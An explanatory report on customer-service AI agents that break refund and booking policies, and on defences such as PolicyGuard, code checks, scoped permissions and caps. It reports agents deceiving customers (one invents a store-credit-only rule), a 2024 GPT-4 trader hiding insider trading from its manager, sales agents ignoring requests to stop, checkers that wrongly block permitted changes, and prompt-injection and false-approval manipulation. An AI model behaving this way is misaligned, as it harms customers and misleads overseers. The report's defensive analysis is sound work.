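The second model raised scores by 6 to 12 percentage points when it used the checklist, but by only 2 when it used the raw policy. Most of the gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse a change. With the checklist, all three agents got all 24 right in every run. Without a check, Sonnet got 23 right every time and the other two got 18. The second model did little to help agents finish the other 26 tasks, which required a permitted change. GPT-5.4 completed only five of those in all four runs, with or without the checklist.

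The gains were also much smaller outside the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4 and the checklist, pass^4 rose from 59.6% to 60.5% in retail and from 19.3% to 20.2% in telecom. The raw-policy version lowered both scores.

A separate check seemed to work better than asking the agent to check itself. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed changes using the same policy and checklist, its airline score rose from 46% to 50%. When a separate copy of the model did the checking, the score rose to 58%. This is a single comparison on 50 tasks, but it suggests the benefit didn't come just from giving the agent another chance to think.

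The checklist version added about one cent to the cost of a conversation. It also added an average delay of 13 seconds per task with GPT-5.4 and 45 seconds with Gemini, which may matter more to customers. Using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as the checker removed almost all of the delay but lowered GPT-5.4's score from 58% to 52%.

### Permitted actions that PolicyGuard blocked

With GPT-5.4 and the checklist, PolicyGuard blocked 109 of 247 proposed changes. Of these blocks, 95 came in tasks where the customer was entitled to a change. Many were probably correct at the time, because the agent had skipped a step and could try again after completing it. The researchers did not judge every block separately, so the share of wrong blocks is unknown.

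The paper examines some clear mistakes by the checker. One customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead." Gemini, acting as the checker, rejected this because it was not the single word "yes". The agent completed that task in all four runs without PolicyGuard, but in only one with it. In another task, the checker required a formal offer of insurance that the customer had already declined, and successes fell from four to two.

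Some of these errors came from the checklist. The researchers compared it with the airline's policy and found that it stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and eight partly, and omitted one. It also listed three free bags for some customers who were allowed four. A company that has a model write its checklist should have someone who knows the policy check it.

PolicyGuard also approved some impossible changes. In one, the agent model claimed that a gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, and the checker model accepted the claim. The booking system, which is ordinary code, looked up the card's balance and rejected the payment.

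PolicyGuard checks an agent's tool calls but not its promises to customers, so it would miss an error like that of the Air Canada chatbot, which told a customer about a refund rule that didn't exist.

### Customers who lie to the agent

Kang and colleagues designed PolicyGuard for cases where the customer is honest and the agent is trying to follow the rules but may skip a step. They also ran a small manipulation test on the 24 refusal tasks, in which customers falsely said that a supervisor had approved their request. GPT-5.4 with the checklist got 21 tasks right in all four runs, down from 24. Without a check, it got 18. These customers followed a fixed script, so the test doesn't show how well PolicyGuard would work against someone who plans around the policy.

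The researchers' follow-up, *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), tested that with CRAFT, IBM's simulated dishonest customer. CRAFT got forbidden changes from an unchecked GPT-5.4 in 20% of attempts (16 of 80), from GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuard in 12.5% (10 of 80), and from GPT-5.4 with the newer PolicyGuide system in 8.7% (7 of 80). With so few successes, the difference between PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide could easily be due to chance.

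PolicyGuide turns the policy into a map of required steps, and a second model checks the agent's position on it after each customer message. This helped most in telecom, where repairs have to follow a set order, and raised pass^4 from 19% to 61%. It costs about 40 cents a conversation. It is also mainly advisory, since an agent can get a blocked change through by immediately repeating the call. According to the paper, PolicyGuide is not a guarantee and should not be the only control on high-stakes actions.

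Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested external checks against persistent, dishonest customers. Across six models, the average failure rate fell from about 39% to 31% with checks written in code, and to 30% with a second model based on PolicyGuard.

### Permissions limited to the customer's own order

The firmest guarantee against an unwanted action is to make the model unable to take it. Suppose Dana logs in to the shop's website before she opens the chat. The shop's software can take her identity from the login and give the refund tool access only to her orders. If someone then persuades the model to refund another customer's headphones, the tool can't find that order and the refund fails, provided the login is secure.

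*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends leaving this decision to the systems that carry out the action rather than to the model. A permission tied to a secure login would also have stopped people from posing as Andon employees on Slack.

The same principle applies to the choice of tools. A bot that answers questions about opening hours doesn't need a refund tool, and an agent that pays refunds doesn't need to change bank details. Heaton (2026) reports in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that researchers that year found support bots whose email features could be misused, so a company should also leave out email unless the job requires it.

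Tight permissions are inconvenient for some customers. A customer who checked out as a guest has no account to log in to, and someone who received the headphones as a gift has no order. Both need another way to prove their claim, or help from a member of staff. Permissions also don't block Lena's request for a late refund, because the order is hers.

### Eligibility tested in code

The shop can stop Lena, whose headphones arrived 45 days ago, by having ordinary code compare the delivery date with today's date before any refund goes through. The same code can confirm that she paid for the item, that she hasn't already had a refund, and that the money is going back to the original card. If she says a manager approved an exception, the code can look for a record of the approval.

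Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four such checks in front of τ-bench's airline tools. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, because actions that break a rule usually also ruin the task. The gain is fairly uncertain, since they ran each task only five times and did not repeat the experiment. They found a similar gain with the weaker GPT-4o mini, and they did repeat that experiment. The checks added little in retail, where the tools already rejected many forbidden requests.

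The results depended heavily on the quality of each check. With GPT-4o mini, the cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked something, and it accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Another check was right only 5% of the time. Bad blocks can do considerable harm. In the PolicyGuard study, ToolGuard stopped more than 70% of the changes that agents proposed, and Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 72% to 58%.

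Writing these checks by hand takes time, so Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a model translate the policy into rules that code could apply. They tested the rules with a small open model as the agent. With the rules in place, the share of its changes to airline records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and in retail the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed somewhat more tasks, so the rules weren't just preventing it from working. The rules took microseconds to make each decision, whereas a check modelled on PolicyGuard made conversations 74% longer.

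In one trial without automatic testing, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules that the model first wrote could not work. One blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the lookups it needed to identify them. The code also left out two retail rules, one of them about where refunds may go, and these accounted for 21 of the 40 retail violations that got through. The guarantee therefore holds only for rules that are written correctly and applied to accurate records.

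A company also has to decide what happens when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the action go ahead, which suits an experiment. A shop that pays refunds should hold the payment and alert staff, or refunds will go out unchecked whenever the software fails.

### Claims that code cannot verify

Code can check when Dana's headphones arrived, but not whether they arrived broken. The order record doesn't include their condition, and the delivery company knows only that it left a parcel. Requiring a photo confirms only that the customer sent one, not that the damage is real.

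Photos are also becoming easier to fake. *AI"图"谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), a report in the newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a man convicted of fraud by a court in Hunan, China. He used AI-made pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit to claim refunds on more than 100 orders, and resold the fruit. The American bedding company Boll & Branch has also received damage photos that appeared to be AI-generated (Modern Retail, 2026). In Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026), Forter calls such claims the fastest-growing kind of return abuse. Forter sells fraud prevention and benefits from retailers' concern, but the court case shows that the method can work many times before anyone stops it.

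The shop can ask for the item back and inspect it before paying a refund. Staff can then see the item rather than rely on the customer's claim, but this adds postage and a longer wait for honest customers. It makes sense for $80 headphones but not for a $6 mug or a box of spoiled fruit.

### A cap on amounts

A cap limits the loss but doesn't determine whether a refund is justified. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a framework for testing policy checks, gives the example of an agent that may transfer money but proposes more than the policy allows. In that case, code has to check the amount as well as the agent's permission to use the tool. A cap would have stopped the deal that gave Ben $50,000 of store credit.

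A limit of $100 per refund allows both Dana's justified $80 claim and Lena's unjustified $80 claim. Someone with a $300 claim might split it into three, so the shop also needs a monthly limit for each customer. A daily limit on the agent's total refunds protects against a sudden rush of claims. These limits are easy to write, but they send some honest customers with expensive or repeated problems to staff.

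### A second model and approval by staff

A second model is useful for requirements that code can't easily check, such as whether Dana agreed to a replacement. It makes a wrong action less likely but can't rule one out, and it may share the agent's weaknesses, especially if both run on the same model. It therefore works best on requests that have already passed the code checks.

Staff can do things that no automatic check can, such as inspecting a returned item, phoning the delivery company, or making an exception for a customer who was in hospital when her parcel arrived. They also make mistakes, and someone who approves 200 refunds a day from the agent's summaries may stop reading them carefully. Reviewers need to see the order record and the customer's own messages.

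The main cost is staff time. If each review takes two minutes and staff cost $20 an hour, reviewing 100,000 refund requests a month costs about $66,700 and occupies about 21 full-time workers. Reviewing 5% of them costs about $3,300. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor quoted by 肖, recommends automatic review for small, ordinary claims and staff review for large orders, new accounts and customers who often ask for refunds. Those customers will still need someone to answer within a reasonable time. The new California law will require this of large companies when a customer asks for a person.

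### An illustrative month of refunds

To illustrate how much these checks might save, suppose a shop gets 100,000 refund requests a month, and 1%, or 1,000, come from people seeking money they are not owed. Each person tries up to four times and stops after a success. Each try has a 5% chance of working, and a refund is $80.

The chance that all four tries fail is 0.95^4, or about 81.5%. In the other 18.5% of cases, at least one try succeeds, which gives about 185 wrongful payments and a loss of $14,840.

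The other 99,000 requests are honest. If the agent decides 2% of them wrongly, it makes 1,980 wrong decisions, more than ten times the number of successful cheats. If half of these are $80 refunds that the policy doesn't allow, the shop loses $79,200. The other half leave 990 customers without money they are owed, and some of them will complain or shop elsewhere.

Suppose the shop adds a code check that blocks any payment that contradicts the order record, such as the delivery date. If three-quarters of the wrongful payments of both kinds contradict the record, overpayments to honest customers fall from $79,200 to $19,800, and payments to dishonest ones from $14,840 to about $3,710. The check doesn't help the 990 customers whom the agent wrongly refused, unless the shop also runs it on refusals and sends any that contradict the record to staff. That would cost little to add because the code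 already exists.

The code reduces losses to dishonest customers only if they don't change their story. If they all learn to say that the goods arrived broken, the code has nothing to check and the loss returns to $14,840. A second model might then help. In the PolicyGuide experiment, PolicyGuard cut CRAFT's success rate by a little over a third. The same reduction here would lower the loss to about $9,500, for roughly $1,100 in model fees. The second model would be less worthwhile if it also blocked many honest customers.

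A shared trick changes the sums much more. Suppose somebody posts a message online that works half the time.

| Dishonest customers | Chance per try | Wrongful payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 185 | $14,840 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 938 | $75,000 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 4,688 | $375,000 |

In the last row, the post has also attracted 4,000 more people. Honest errors don't spread this way. If the trick relies on a false delivery date, the code check stops every payment, however many people try it. If it relies on a claim of damage, a cap is more useful. A limit of 500 automatic refunds a month for damaged goods would keep the loss to $40,000. But once the shop reached that limit, honest customers with broken headphones would have to wait for staff.

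The 1% is only an assumption, and it may be too low. According to Mondaq's *The rise of AI generated damage claims*, some studies suggest that more than one in ten returns may be fraudulent. If 10% of requests were dishonest and each try still had a 5% chance of success, the shop would lose about $148,400 to cheats and $72,000 in overpayments to honest customers. A shop should check its own refund records before deciding which problem to tackle first.

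## Whether the failures show too little intelligence or too little control

A check outside the model can stop a wrong refund whatever the cause, but the cause affects how long a company will need the check. If models pay refunds they shouldn't because they misunderstand the rules or the customer, more capable models should need less supervision. If they break rules they can state correctly, the problem could persist even as models become more capable.

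### Three explanations

One explanation is that the chatbots were not intelligent enough. A competent clerk would not sell a new Tahoe for a dollar or $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The chatbots agreed to both, so on this view they must have failed to understand something that the clerk understands. Models' scores on support tasks have risen steeply, so better models should eventually stop making these mistakes. OpenAI comes closest to this view. In March 2026 it wrote that smarter models had become less vulnerable to crude injected instructions, and that it expected "a maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering (manipulation through lies and pressure) better than a human agent. It added that relying on such a model would not always be feasible or worth the cost.

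According to the control explanation, a model can understand a rule and still break it, so granting a request that a clerk would have refused doesn't prove that the model misunderstood. Training makes a model more likely to follow a rule in situations like those it was trained on, but it doesn't make breaking the rule impossible, and customers can keep changing their story until they find one that works. A more capable model won't necessarily give the company's rule more weight than a customer's plea. People were making this argument within weeks of ChatGPT's release in 2022, when users found that it could explain its rules well and then break them.

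The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, holds a much broader version of this view. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites OpenAI's 2023 statement that its training methods relied on human supervision, which would not work for systems much smarter than people. That argument applies only loosely to a refund agent. Staff can easily tell that a refund on day 45 breaks a 30-day rule, so if developers can't train a model to follow that rule, there must be another reason.

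The deployment explanation leaves open why the model gave in. Anyone who deals with strangers all day will sometimes believe a lie, so companies limit what a junior clerk can refund alone. A company that lets an easily persuaded program issue any refund has removed a limit it would keep for a new employee. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies to assume that, at worst, an attacker could do through an agent anything they could do with direct access to its tools. For the same reason, OpenAI advises companies to cap an agent's refunds, as an employer would cap a worker's.

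This explanation is compatible with either of the others, since it concerns how much an error costs rather than how often errors happen. It explains less about a case like Air Canada's, where the chatbot had no unusual authority, because even the most junior clerk may tell customers the refund policy.

### Asking the model outside the conversation

A shop can separate the first two explanations by asking the model about the rule when no customer is present. Suppose an agent refunds Lena's headphones on day 45 because she claims that someone approved it by phone. The shop gives a fresh copy of the same model the policy, the order record and her claim, and asks whether the policy allows the refund. If the answer is yes, the model has misread the rule or the evidence, and a more capable model may do better. If the answer is no, the agent paid the refund even though the model could work out that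 the policy didn't allow it.

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security researchers Schneier and Raghavan (2026) note that a chatbot will answer no if asked whether a fast-food worker should hand a customer all the money. They argue that a model deployed in that job might still be talked into handing it over.

A single answer is weak evidence, because the same model can respond differently each time. The shop could ask the question 50 times and run the conversation 50 times. If the model answers correctly 49 times but refuses Lena only 30 times, a failure to understand the written rule can't easily explain the gap of 38 percentage points. The shop should also test the model with a polite customer who makes the same request without a false story, to see whether the pressure made the difference.

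| Answer when asked separately | Polite customer | Customer who lies or insists | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Pays | Pays | The model misreads the rule |
| Right | Pays | Pays | The model doesn't apply a rule it can state |
| Right | Refuses | Pays | The lie or the pressure changes the outcome |
| Can't tell from the records | Pays | Pays | The model lacks a fact it needs |

The last row is a separate case because neither a more intelligent model nor a more obedient one can apply a rule to a fact it doesn't have. Suppose the finance team has frozen refunds on Omar's account, but the support agent can't see the freeze. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models on requests with this kind of gap, and the models broke the company's policy in 90 to 98% of the risky cases. A checking system with access to the missing facts classified about 93%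 of all cases correctly but missed 37 violations.

### Models that state a rule and then break it

Qin and Zhao (2026), in *R2A-Sales*, nearly run the separating test. They wrote rules for sales agents at three fictional businesses, on matters such as unverified prices and consent to registration. For each case, they first asked the model a single question about how to apply the rule. Then they put the model in a sales conversation of up to six turns, with the same rule, facts and tools. They ran 912 of these pairs in Chinese on each of eight models, most of them small or inexpensive.

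The models answered 89.9% to 99.1% of the separate questions correctly, but they reached a safe ending without a serious violation in only 3.0% to 17.3% of conversations. In most of the failures, the model kept pursuing the sale after the customer had set a limit, such as asking it to stop.

That gap overstates how often a model broke a rule it could state. A conversation that broke no rule but ran out of turns also counted as a failure. The conversations gave the models more ways to go wrong, too. In one pair, GPT-5 mini correctly separated a confirmed tuition price from fees that nobody had verified. In the conversation, it offered again to check the fees after the customer asked it to stop selling, a mistake about persistence rather than price. A language model identified most of the violations, and Qin and Zhao did not publish a comparison of its judgements with people's.

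They also replaced the sales goal with neutral assistance for one small model, Qwen3-8B. The share of conversations with serious violations fell from 67.8% to 53.6%. The sales goal seems to explain some of the violations, but more than half of the conversations had one even without it. Following a rule over several turns requires the model to keep track of what the customer has said and choose suitable tools, so some of the remaining violations may come from a lack of ability.

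Agents in other jobs also break rules they have read. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arrange medical care. In 76% of runs, the agents opened the instructions on when to get consent, but they often broke them anyway, for example by scheduling care without the patient's permission. Runs that achieved the required outcomes but broke a rule took 80 steps on average, against 56 for those that broke none, so the agents weren't saving effort. The longer runs may have involved harder tasks, though, and opening a document doesn't prove that a model can apply it.

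An agent can also break a rule because it conflicts with a goal. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes signals from an organisation, such as pressure from a manager, that lead agents to weigh the costs and benefits of following a firm rule. It builds on a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure to perform, made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason from its manager. Strong prohibitions in the prompt made the deception less common but did not end it.

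### Refunds that customers were owed

An August 2026 study, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, applied a similar test to customer service. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, covers eight kinds of service, including retail refunds, airline refunds and billing disputes. Each rule is based on a law or a retailer's published policy. In 64 of the 112 cases, the customer was entitled to the outcome they wanted, and in the other 48 the correct response was to refuse it.

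Before each conversation, the model received the policy and the customer's record and answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed. The researchers scored the model for deception only if it answered correctly. The model then dealt with a simulated customer for up to ten turns under one of three sets of instructions. The first told it to resolve the request accurately. The second gave it a private business reason to deny the customer what they were owed, without mentioning lying. The third told it to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation.

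The table gives results for seven of the 18 models. The last three columns show how often the agent made a false claim to a customer with a valid entitlement, averaged over customers with low, medium and high trust in the agent.

| Model | Correct about what was owed | Told to be accurate | Given a reason to deny | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
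| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0.5% | 37.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 100% | 1.6% | 35.4% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 86.4% |

The 18 models averaged about 24% when given a business reason and 69% when ordered to lie. In one example, a customer received a charging station without the power adapter it needed and was entitled to a refund on their card. The agent, a small Llama model, wrote in its private reasoning that it had to issue a refund "without giving in to their request". It then made up a rule that customers closing their accounts could receive only store credit.

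These errors are hard to attribute to ignorance, because the models had just answered correctly and made few false claims when told to be accurate. However, the opening question confirmed only that the model could identify what the customer was owed, and some of the false claims concerned other things, such as fees or deadlines. Counting only conversations in which the agent never mentioned the option the customer was owed lowered the rate with a business reason from 21.9% to 14.7% across the 15 models with available records. A GPT-5.1 judge identified the false claims and agreed with human reviewers about 93% of the time on a sample of 60.

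The business reason was also strong. In the retail cases, the prompt included a warning that a cash refund would count against the agent and an instruction to avoid paying one "by any means available to you". An agent that lied was therefore following one of the company's instructions while breaking the company's written policy. This is evidence that a model can state a rule and act against it, but it doesn't show that the company had lost control of the model. The evidence also concerns refunds that agents wrongly withheld, whereas Lena's agent paid one it should have refused.

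The results suggest that developers can make models keep to some rules under pressure. GPT-5.5 made no false claims even when the company's prompt ordered it to lie, and Opus 4.8 made almost none. Their developers had apparently trained them to be honest enough to override the deploying company's instructions. Whether a model is under control therefore depends partly on whose rules it is supposed to follow. A shop may find that a model follows its developer's rule against lying much more reliably than the shop's own rule against late refunds.

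Changing this behaviour through further training was harder. The researchers trained a small Llama model on examples in which the customer received what they were owed, and the share of conversations with false claims fell from 51% to 40%. The experiment was small, and a developer with far more data might reduce false claims much further.

Among the 11 models that lied most often, lies also succeeded more with trusting customers (58%) than with distrustful ones (about 18%). The customers were also language models, so real people may behave differently. But a shop that relies on complaints to find wrongly refused refunds could miss most of those involving customers who trust it.

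### Applying the test to the earlier cases

We know too little about several of the earlier cases to apply the test. Nobody knows what kind of program Air Canada used, or what it would have answered if asked separately about the bereavement rule. Moffatt didn't pressure the chatbot, so a wrong answer to that question would point to missing or outdated information, or a misreading. Klarna published no examples of wrong answers. At the Chevrolet dealership, logs showed that the bot often rejected silly requests, so it could apply some of its limits. There is no record of anyone asking it whether a dealer should sell a new Tahoe for a dollar, though it would probably have said no.

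Other failures came mainly from missing or wrong facts. BMW Toronto's chatbot used a mislabelled figure, and the agent that took orders for $5 MacBooks couldn't see who was really messaging it, so a separate copy of either model would probably have made the same mistake. The forged board minutes at the Wall Street Journal are a less clear case, because a more careful agent might have asked Andon whether they were real.

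The τ-bench results show the clearest lack of ability. Even with exactly the right documents and no dishonest customer, the best model in the original banking test failed most of the tasks. Newer models do better, as we would expect if the problem were too little intelligence. But that is a weaker explanation for why the same model passes a task on one run and fails it on the next, and the Princeton study found that this kind of consistency had improved much less than accuracy.

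In IBM's experiments, Qwen2.5 sometimes changed an order after the checking tool had rejected the customer's token. The agent had both the rule and the tool's result, so a lack of information is an unlikely explanation. The airline results are harder to classify because the researchers did not ask GPT-4o separately whether each change was allowed. It often made forbidden changes for a customer with no planned tactics, but it may have misread the fare rules, or read them correctly and made the changes anyway.

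Project Vend comes close to the test by accident. When someone raised the issue directly, the agent that decided to stop offering discount codes could evidently reach the right conclusion, as could the one that sold Ben his store credit. The first agent soon offered the codes again, but it is unknown whether the agent gave in because it was eager to help, as Anthropic suspects, or lost track of its decision.

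PolicyGuard offers a more controlled comparison. GPT-5.4 did better on the airline tasks when a separate copy checked its proposed changes than when it checked them itself. The copy had the same ability and saw the same conversation, but it wasn't trying to complete the customer's request. The difference was only four tasks, so this is weak evidence that the agent's role affects its judgement.

The cases don't support a single explanation. A more capable model would help with complicated banking procedures, and better records would have helped BMW Toronto. The control explanation best fits the failures in which the model had the rule and the relevant fact but acted against them. A better-written prompt is also least likely to be enough in those cases.

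### Staff are deceived too

People are easier to fool than the comparison with a competent clerk suggests. Schneier and Raghavan describe a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, posing as a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. Those managers presumably knew that this wasn't part of their job. If a person can understand a rule and still break it for a convincing caller, a model that does the same doesn't necessarily have a defect peculiar to machines.

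Schneier and Raghavan still consider current models far more gullible than people. A worker who senses that something is wrong can pause and ask a manager, while a model tends to make the decision itself. They attribute models' overconfidence and eagerness to please to training, which developers could change. They give examples but don't measure the difference between models and people. To measure it, researchers would have to test models and trained staff with the same dishonest customers, which neither IBM's experiment nor Project Vend did.

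Even if a model and a clerk were equally easy to fool, the risks would differ. A clerk who has paid out on a false story may recognise it next time and warn colleagues. A model usually starts each chat with no memory of the last one, and every copy has the same weaknesses. But the company can change the instructions for every copy at once, which is much faster than retraining 200 people. That only helps if the new instructions work, and IBM's reminders only partly worked.

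### Detecting a lie takes intelligence

Another objection is that the separating test makes the task too easy. When the shop asks whether a refund on day 45 is allowed, the question draws attention to the date. In the conversation, the agent has to notice that the date matters while Lena talks about a phone call and threatens to complain. Judging whom to believe is part of intelligence, so an agent that falls for her story may lack intelligence even if it can recite the rule.

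The shop can answer part of this objection by giving the separate copy the whole conversation and asking only what the agent should do next. If the copy also accepts Lena's claim, the model has trouble spotting the lie. If it points out that the records contain no approval, the model was able to spot the lie, but the agent didn't use that ability. The objection also doesn't cover failures without a lie, such as the sales agents that kept selling after customers told them to stop.

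"Intelligence" may be too broad a word here. Tests with simulated fraudsters led He and colleagues to conclude that resisting a deceptive story and resisting injected instructions are separate abilities, so a model can be better than its rivals at one and still do poorly at the other.

### Newer models don't always resist better

Greater capability does not seem to be enough, because newer and larger models do not consistently give in less often. In Zhang's small test, GPT-5 gave in more often than the older GPT-4o. When there was a business reason to make false claims, Gemini 3.5 Flash made them about three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of instructions hidden in material that agents read, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5 Nano.

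A larger comparison also found little relation between models' capability and their resistance to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempted attacks by 464 people on 13 models. The attacks' success rates correlated only weakly with the models' scores on a science test, and the correlation could easily have been due to chance. Differences between developers' training methods seemed to matter more.

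None of this shows that models get worse as they become more capable. Within Anthropic's Claude family, the stronger models in that competition resisted attacks better, and OpenAI's newest models withstand nearly all of its direct attacks. But developers train models specifically against such attacks, so the gains may come from that training as much as from general ability. A shop can't assume that a model that scores higher in mathematics or coding will be better at refusing a late refund request.

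### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

In 2025 and 2026, security specialists and OpenAI said they did not expect a complete solution soon, if ever. David C doubted in December 2025 that anyone would find one, and said a company that can't accept the remaining risk may need to avoid using a language model for the job. He also warned of a wave of breaches if companies build models into their products without planning for that risk.

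Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams against people. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its web-browsing agent. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks it had discovered. The company hopes people will eventually trust the agent as they would a capable, security-conscious colleague, which is a lower standard than a guarantee.

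Schneier and Raghavan wrote in January 2026 that general safeguards were impossible with current models. They were less sure about future models, since nobody knows whether a model that receives trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel can ever be immune to prompt injection. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

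These statements are consistent with GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score against direct attacks, because a defence can stop nearly every known attack without guaranteeing that it will stop new ones. Even a defence that stopped every such attack would leave many customer service problems unsolved, because a customer can lie about a delivery date or a manager's approval without giving the model any instructions.

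David C recommends a design rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its powers should drop to that person's. Once a support agent reads Omar's repair report, it should be able to do only what Omar could do himself on the shop's website. If the website lets customers return an item within 30 days by pressing a button, the agent can safely press it for him. If Omar would have to submit a claim and wait for a decision, the agent should be able to submit the claim but not approve it.
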